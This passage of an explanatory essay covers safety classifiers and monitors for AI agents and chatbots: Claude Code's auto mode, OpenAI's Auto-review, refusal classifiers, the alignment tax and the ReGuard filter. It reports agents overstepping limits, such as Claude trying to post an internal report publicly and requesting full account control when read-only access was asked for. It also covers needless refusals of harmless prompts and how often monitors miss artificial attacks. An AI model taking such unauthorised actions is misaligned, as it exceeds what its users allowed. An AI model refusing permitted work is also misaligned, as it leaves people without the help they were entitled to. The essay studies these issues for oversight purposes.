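Anthropic later reduced misses another way, by giving the classifier more information. For example, when a command could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives a list of what would be lost. When a programmer's code is about to go to a shared site, it receives information on whether the site is public or private. These details help because the same command can be routine in one setting and harmful in another.

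Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier before and after such changes, using artificial attacks. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses. Its announcement gives no matching figure for false alarms, so it isn't clear whether they increased.

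### What a 0.4% error rate does to a long session

An agent working for several hours may need hundreds of checks. If each check of a harmless action has a 0.4% chance of a wrong block, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in 200 checks is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

So more than half of such sessions would have at least one harmless action blocked, even though the classifier correctly allows 99.6% of them. The first stage alone would block about 17 harmless actions in the same session. In practice the errors probably cluster, because a classifier that misclassifies one command in a project is likely to misclassify similar ones. Wrongly blocked actions would then be concentrated in fewer sessions, with several in each.

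A user's opinion of the blocks also depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous. Anthropic hasn't published that rate, so the table applies the 0.4% and 17% figures to 10,000 checked actions at three assumed rates.

| Assumed share of dangerous actions | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 40 | 17% |
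| 1 in 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |

If 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, 49 of every 50 blocks are mistakes, even though the classifier stops 83% of the dangerous actions. With the first stage alone, only about one block in 900 would be correct. A safer agent increases the share of blocks that are false alarms because it attempts fewer dangerous actions.

The same arithmetic makes customers' experience hard to interpret. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Gusto, an American software company, had at least one block in roughly 10% of its sessions from mid-May 2026. Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing people down. But with a 0.4% rate of wrong blocks, sessions averaging about 26 checks would produce that figure even if the agent never attempted anything dangerous. One Gusto engineer said the blocks he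 had seen made sense, which is better evidence than the count but is only one person's experience.

### Why a wrong block costs so little

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent continues working. It receives the reason for the block and an instruction to respect the boundary and look for a safer way to do the task. Anthropic calls this "deny-and-continue" and says that a wrong block usually leads to a single retry. If every wrong block ended the session, more than half of sessions with 200 checks would fail, and users would soon go back to bypass mode.

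A correct block works the same way. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. In another case, a user asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the account.

An agent that could keep trying forever would eventually benefit from a classifier error, so auto mode returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. At a 0.4% error rate, a session would reach 20 wrong blocks after about 5,000 checks on average, compared with about 235 at the first stage's 8.5%. The second stage therefore allows sessions to run for hours without interrupting the user.

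Retrying by another route is a better fallback than standing still, as the waiting robotaxis did in San Francisco, but it works only when another route exists. If the task requires the blocked action, the agent either gives up or asks someone. When nobody is there to ask, as in an automated script, Claude Code ends the session.

### From an option to the default

Anthropic first released auto mode as a preview that customers had to switch on. On 7 August 2026 it announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. It stopped charging those customers for the extra computation. Large organisations and API users still had to opt in. In late October, Anthropic extended the default to most of its other Claude apps on the same three plans. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete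 User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Automated scripts and the configuration for American health data still started in manual mode.

Whether auto mode loosened the guardrails depends on what each user did before. Any check is an improvement for the quarter of sessions that started in bypass mode, but Anthropic called it "arguably a regression" for someone who read every command carefully. Auto mode also had to be convenient enough that people would leave it on. The F-16's designers ranked not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions for the same reason.

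If careful reviewers caught 95% of dangerous actions but a quarter of sessions had no checks, human review would catch about 71% overall, assuming every session is equally dangerous. A classifier that stays on in every session and catches 83% would do better on average, but that average gives careful reviewers no reason to switch, since they already catch more than the classifier would.

Some customers use auto mode for some tasks and manual review for others. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, uses auto mode for investigations and log audits, but checks each command by hand when a session can change live systems. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses it for all his own coding but reviews each action when Claude comments on a colleague's work. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. After 50 prompts, the testers refused only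 one in 20 dangerous commands, so manual review probably works best in short, infrequent sessions.

The commercial benefit is substantial. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic found that, among business customers, users of auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes for review. But these users had chosen auto mode and may have been more productive anyway.

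### OpenAI's version of the same change

OpenAI found the same habits among users of its coding agent, Codex, which normally runs in a sandbox and asks for permission before doing anything outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that frustrated users switched to "Full Access" mode, which has no such boundary, or approved commands they didn't fully understand. A sizable minority of users within OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python".

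In April 2026 OpenAI introduced Auto-review, in which a second agent answers permission requests. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, only the reviewer changes, and the sandbox keeps the same limits on files and the network.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside the company. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user. Auto-review approved 713 and rejected seven. After four of those rejections, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask. Interruptions fell from 720 to three, consistent with the company's overall estimate of about 200 times fewer.

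In a separate sample from March 2026, Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox. On artificial tests, it rejected 90.3% of overeager actions. Auto mode's 83% comes from real cases, so comparing it with the 90.3% doesn't show which company's check is better. The 99.1% isn't directly comparable with Claude Code's 0.4% either, because an approval rate counts correct and wrong rejections together.

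A reliable sandbox around the agent greatly reduces mistaken rejections without making the reviewer more permissive. A reviewer that wrongly rejects 1% of harmless requests makes about 100 mistakes if it has to check all 10,000 actions, but only about seven if the sandbox leaves 720 to check. However, the reviewer can't see what happens inside the sandbox, as Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge, so the sandbox must contain nothing that the agent could seriously damage.

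OpenAI wrote that people will bypass a defence that is "slow, noisy, or cumbersome", and that it had accepted an agent that finds somewhat fewer faults in programmers' code in return for fewer false alarms. The same trade is riskier for a check on an agent's actions, because deleting the wrong database does its damage at once, while a fault missed in code review may still come to light in later tests.

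### When a chatbot refuses a harmless question

Companies also use classifiers to check what people ask a model and what it writes back, for instance to stop it from helping someone make a chemical weapon. False alarms from these classifiers are harder to recover from, because a coding agent can try another command when one is blocked, while a student whose chemistry question triggers the classifier doesn't get an answer.

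Anthropic's first prototype of its safety classifiers refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an improved version that raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance in the sample, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A service that spends $100 million a year running its models would pay almost $24 million more, mostly to check harmless conversations.

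*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes a two-stage design, like auto mode's, that reduced both needless refusals and computation. One classifier screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more computation. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used one-fortieth of the computation that a single large classifier would need to read every exchange. In a million harmless conversations, a refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals, compared with 3,800 at 0.38%.

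When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it acknowledged that its safety classifiers sometimes flagged normal content, and it let users continue interrupted conversations with an older model that posed less risk. It also reported that false alarms had fallen tenfold since it first described the classifiers. Determining whether this came from better classifiers or a more lenient threshold would require knowing what share of harmful content they missed over the same period.

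OpenAI loosened its restrictions more openly. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users' mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He said new tools now let OpenAI safely relax the restrictions in most cases. The complaint was reasonable, since restrictions meant for a vulnerable minority had affected everyone. But Altman's post gave no rates of wrongful refusals or missed risks, so outsiders couldn't check whether the new tools protected users as well as the old limits had.

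### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that its single overriding objective is for people to keep meaningful control over AI. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks that control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model that can finish a task only by working around a rule must let the task fail.

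This is close to the reverse of the F-16's order of priorities. But the F-16's designers were deciding how often a filter should override a pilot, while Microsoft's draft is about how the task policy should behave when something blocks it. A model that follows the draft could still work under a check that rarely intervenes, and it would then lose few tasks because it would seldom be blocked.

The draft's drawbacks have not been measured yet. Microsoft was not using the draft in training when it was published, and planned to revise it after a public consultation and apply the new version from 2027. If it works as intended, some tasks will go unfinished, which customers will be able to compare with the results of less restrictive competitors.

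A rule that gives people control over a model doesn't ensure that they use that control well. In Claude Code's manual mode, users made the final decision on every command, and testers approved 86% of the dangerous ones.

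## Is the alignment tax the same problem as a conservative safety filter?

Guardrails check what a model does while it runs. Developers also make models safer through training, which changes the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. The alignment tax is the capability, money or time they give up to do this. It resembles the performance lost to a conservative filter because in both cases much of the loss comes from poor design, and better design can recover it. But nobody can define harmful text as precisely as the edge of the cart's safe set, so it is much harder to tell how much of a model's caution is unnecessary.

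### From a talk to a benchmark score

Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described a possible tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and having one that is competent.

Early results were encouraging. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) found that modest interventions such as prompting did not compromise the performance of large models. When OpenAI first trained its InstructGPT models on human feedback, they got somewhat worse at question answering and translation, but mixing in some of the original training data removed most of these losses.

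Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, described three kinds of tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is the ability a model loses when it is aligned. A development tax is the money and effort that alignment takes. For InstructGPT, Leike roughly guessed this at 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. This was about nine months for GPT-3, and by the time of Leike's post OpenAI could do the same work in three months.

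Researchers now mostly measure the performance tax, as a drop in test scores:

tax = score before safety training − score after safety training.

The score is often an average over several benchmarks, as in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026), and an average can hide a large loss in one ability. Leike preferred to measure the extra computation a model needs to regain its old performance. The tax is 100% if the model has to attempt every task twice, and 10% if it needs a second attempt on one task in ten. This measure expresses lost ability as a monetary cost, but it works only for abilities that more attempts can restore.

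### Reasoning models that got worse at reasoning

Some of the largest losses have appeared in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open reasoning model, s1.1-32B, to refuse harmful questions, using 1,000 examples. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, paired each harmful question with a short, fixed chain of thought and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contained long chains of thought. They then tested the model on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of PhD-level science questions, and asked it 1,000 new harmful questions.

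| Version of the model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| After further training on DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| After further training on SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the model's reasoning score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training in this way.

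Their own data give some reason to doubt that. DirectRefusal teaches a model to think briefly as well as to refuse, which probably hurts it on problems that need long reasoning. When they trained another model, LIMO32B, on SafeChain, its science score fell from 49.5 to 41.4 while its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Since that model lost ability without becoming safer, the loss can't have been a trade-off for safety.

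Part of the apparent gain in safety, as measured by the harmful score, may be excess caution. Huang and colleagues treat a question asking for the F-word in Spanish as harmful, and they didn't measure how often the trained models refused harmless questions.

### Protecting abilities during safety training

Several newer methods try to change only the parts of a model that its other abilities don't use. Suppose one part of a network computes 3x + 2y, and y is zero whenever the model works on mathematics or code, but not when someone asks for something harmful. Safety training can then change the 2 without affecting any answer about mathematics or code, as long as it doesn't change the 3.

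Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, find such harmless changes in every layer of a model. They run the model on 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code, and record the inputs to each layer in a matrix K. If W holds the layer's weights, they allow a change Δ only if ΔK is approximately zero, because then

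(W + Δ)K ≈ WK,

and the layer's output on those examples stays almost the same.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HarmBench benchmark fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, while the score on a mathematics test rose from 74.8 to 75.1. On Llama 3 8B, most scores also stayed within a point, but the win rate for following instructions fell from 96.2% to 93.2%. Both models had already had safety training from their makers, so these figures measure only the effect of adding more.

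Developers more often limit the loss of ability by penalizing a model for drifting away from its original behaviour. In Niu and colleagues' tests, this penalty preserved the model's abilities but made the safety training much less effective, since the original behaviour includes the harmful answers. Their own method has a milder version of the same trade-off. When they increased the number of protected examples from 500 to 2,000, the model kept more of its abilities but became less safe, because fewer changes remained available. The number of examples works somewhat like a filter's margin, except that a larger number protects performance and reduces safety.

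Other methods work on the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights most quickly improves the training objective. Suppose a model has only two weights, safety training would change them by (3, −1), and improving at mathematics would mean moving along (0, 1). The −1 in the safety update would make the model slightly worse at mathematics. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove the part of the update that lies along the mathematics direction, which leaves (3, 0). Across ten benchmarks, this raised the average gain from training from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama 3.1 8B. The average mixes safety with capability, so it doesn't show how much of the tax the method removed. They also point out that poor data and badly calibrated refusals cause some of the tax, in addition to interference between gradients.

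*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this correction only when the two directions conflict. It would change (3, −1) to (3, 0) but leave (3, 1) alone, because that update also helps with mathematics. It combines this with reinforcement learning in which another model grades each response. The grader checks, for example, that the reasoning identifies harmful intent and that the answer is consistent with the reasoning.

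On a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8 and the average capability score fell from 65.5 to 64.8. *SAVeR²* describes this as effectively eliminating the alignment tax, but one of the two coding scores in the capability average fell from 39.8 to 33.7. On DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the score on a general knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

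The capability tests also did not measure the largest drawback, which was needless refusals. The 7-billion-parameter model with these scores refused 48% of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, compared with 5% before training. Further training on harmless prompts reduced this to 22% but lowered the average score on two safety tests from 99.0 to 96.1. These refusals are nuisance interventions, even though no separate filter makes them. A user with a chemistry question would probably mind a needless refusal much more than a one-point drop in a benchmark average.

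### Adding good examples before safety training

Developers can also start earlier, when the model first learns from text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations for about 1% of the text. They then asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The added documents reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on scenarios the documents hadn't covered.

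Much of the difference remained after later safety training. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. It averaged 45 on seven capability tests, compared with 49 for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only near the end of the initial training lowered the average score by 2 points and kept most of the benefit. This approach also lets a developer improve an existing model without starting again.

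Each full training run took about 20,000 hours of computation on a high-end chip, so Tice and colleagues couldn't repeat the runs to measure how much scores vary by chance. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and they were tested on choosing the better of two written options, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

### Is the loss inherent?

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, and notes that earlier remedies still left a slight one. Later evidence suggests that large losses on ordinary tasks come mainly from the training method. In Niu and colleagues' comparison, an older method called SafeRLHF cut Qwen's mathematics score from 74.8 to 44.6 and more than doubled the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench, to 32.3%.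 A method that worsens both results is a poor method, like a filter that is too strict in some places and too lax in others.

A model can also be both safe and good at reasoning. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 models with harmful prompts, and the three safest were all reasoning models. Their developers presumably put more work into safety than Huang and colleagues, who used 1,000 examples.

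It is much harder to tell whether the remaining loss is zero. Differences of a point or two may be chance, and researchers often don't check. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 papers on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Some loss on borderline requests is probably inherent. A student and a poisoner can type the same question, and a model that sees only the text has to treat them alike. The ball-maze filter had the same problem when its world model didn't record where the block was. More information about the user would help, but a model often has no reliable way to get it.

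### Why a rival's choices matter

A developer that accepts the alignment tax may lose customers to one that doesn't. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), warned that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption". Leike argued that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch between similar models. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that made some legitimate uses harder, and two competitors with fewer restrictions became more widely used. Leike acknowledged that the products also differed in other ways, so the restrictions may not explain the result.

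This pressure can influence when training stops. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to monitor capability during reinforcement learning and to stop when the drop in score on a general knowledge test passes a threshold, typically 2–5%. A developer who follows this rule stops once the model has lost that much capability, however safe the model is by then.

Competition doesn't always work against alignment. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to ordinary models of similar size, because training had made it more helpful as well as less harmful. The alignment tax also matters less when a system isn't for sale. In Leike's example, AI systems do the alignment research for a new model at 1% of the model's development cost, so a tax of 1,000% would raise that to only 11%.

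According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax*, Christiano's approaches include both reducing the tax and persuading developers to pay it. As Leike suggested, enforcing standards for every company would make the tax easier to pay, because rivals would have to pay it too.

### A safety filter for language-model agents

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a guardrail for language-model agents directly on the theory of safety filters. Most guardrails refuse outputs they classify as harmful. Pandya and colleagues argue that refusal fails when an agent is already in danger. For example, an agent driving a car towards an obstacle will crash if it refuses to steer.

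Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a language model with about a billion parameters. It reads a text description of the situation and estimates the safety value V for each possible action, using a version of the equation that reachability filters solve. When the proposed action has a negative value, ReGuard replaces it with the action that has the highest value. It learned these values by trial and error in simulators that measured actual outcomes, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget. It needs no access to the agent's weights, so the same guardrail can protect different agents.

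The first test was a driving task. A simulated car moves at a constant 10 m/s towards a goal, past two round obstacles, and every half second the agent chooses to steer left, right or straight ahead. Pandya and colleagues first let each system drive on its own, as a test of its fallback:

| System in control | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with exact knowledge of the car's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
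| Recovery policy trained to copy that filter | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Recovery policy trained on a language model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |

Four other general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, did worse than GPT-5. Although ReGuard received only text, it came within 8 points of the filter that was given the exact state.

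ReGuard was hardly conservative as a monitor. It wrongly rejected about 1% of the actions after which the best fallback could still have kept the car safe, while GPT-5 rejected 94%. But ReGuard overestimated its own fallback, missing 44% of the actions from which that fallback would fail.

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to protect three language-model drivers of different sizes. They compared it with a classifier modelled on LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail, which they retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. When it predicted a crash, the classifier ended the run. It had the lowest failure rate because a run that ended early didn't count as a crash, but its drivers reached the goal no more often than drivers with no guardrail. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three drivers.

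Adding a fallback to the classifier barely helped, even when the fallback was the policy that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs on its own. The classifier predicted crashes only one step ahead, when they were often already unavoidable. The car covers 5 m per step and has a turning radius of 12 m, so it has to start turning more than two steps away to avoid a wall straight ahead. The monitor has to be matched to the fallback, as it is in the cart's filter, so that it triggers while the fallback can still prevent a crash.

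In the second test, an online shopping task, the agent had to get a cart below a $50 budget before checkout and could remove at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and the model ReGuard was built from succeeded with five. A difference of two carts is weak evidence. The test also checked only whether the total was under budget, not whether shoppers kept the items they most wanted.

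In the third test, ReGuard gave written advice to a simulated human driver, played by another language model. When it gave advice only if the driver was about to do something dangerous, safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2% and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. It intervened on 62% of steps, a rate that depends as much on the driver's behavior as on the guardrail. With a second driver, who took advice only when it sounded urgent, safe arrivals rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. But Pandya and colleagues included the correct action in ReGuard's prompt, so this tested only whether it could persuade the driver.

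All three tests took place in simulators that could measure exactly how close the agent was to failure. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many real tasks have no such simulator, that ReGuard handles only the failure it was trained to avoid, and that it has no formal guarantee. The driving fallback had learned to reach the goal as well as avoid the obstacles, which helps explain why it preserved performance so well. If an agent does many kinds of work, developers couldn't train its fallback for every goal in advance.

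### Comparing the two problems

| | Safety filter on a robot | Safety training of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the cost arises | At runtime, when the filter changes an action | In the weights, so it can affect any answer |
| Who pays | The operator and passengers, in time and comfort | The developer, in money and customers, and users, in ability and refusals |
| Who can remove the protection | Often the operator, with a switch or a setting | The developer, or anyone who downloads an open model |
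| Can anyone define the unsafe region? | Often, in terms of distances and speeds | Only partly, because harm depends on who uses an answer and how |
| Is there a safe fallback? | Often, such as braking or pulling up | Refusal, which is safe only when doing nothing does no harm |
| Are failures visible? | Collisions are, but lost margin isn't | Often not, because the harm may happen later and elsewhere |

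The analogy is most useful for deciding what to measure. Like a filter, a trained model can achieve a low failure rate by refusing to do anything, so researchers have to measure its needless refusals and its abilities as well as its failure rate.

The alignment tax can affect more of a system's behavior than a safety filter does. A filter leaves approved actions unchanged, so braking for a wall doesn't make the cart worse at turning corners. Safety training can make a model worse at mathematics even when no one asks for anything harmful. Runtime guardrails on language models avoid this problem because they leave approved answers unchanged, but they still have to distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones.

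The two problems also differ in who can remove the protection. The cart's owner can move the braking point, but someone who uses a commercial model can't edit its weights and can only complain or switch to a competitor. The pressure therefore falls on the developer, whose decision affects every user at once. Open models are the exception. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) points out that anyone can download them, including people who want to misuse them, and *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares ordinary models with versions that have lost their refusal mechanism but kept most of their capabilities. Safety training with a smaller alignment tax gives developers less reason to leave it out, but it doesn't stop someone else from removing the protection.

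The analogy fails most clearly at the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. An engineer can calculate how much of the cart's margin is unnecessary, and the separation theorem shows that a perfect filter needn't reduce the best safe performance. The calculation and the theorem both require a known failure set. ReGuard had one because a budget and a distance are numbers. For a chatbot answering questions about chemistry, developers have only examples that people or other models have labelled as harmful or harmless. If a model starts refusing less after retraining, they can check it against more labelled examples, but they have no equivalent of the stopping distance for calculating how much margin is left.
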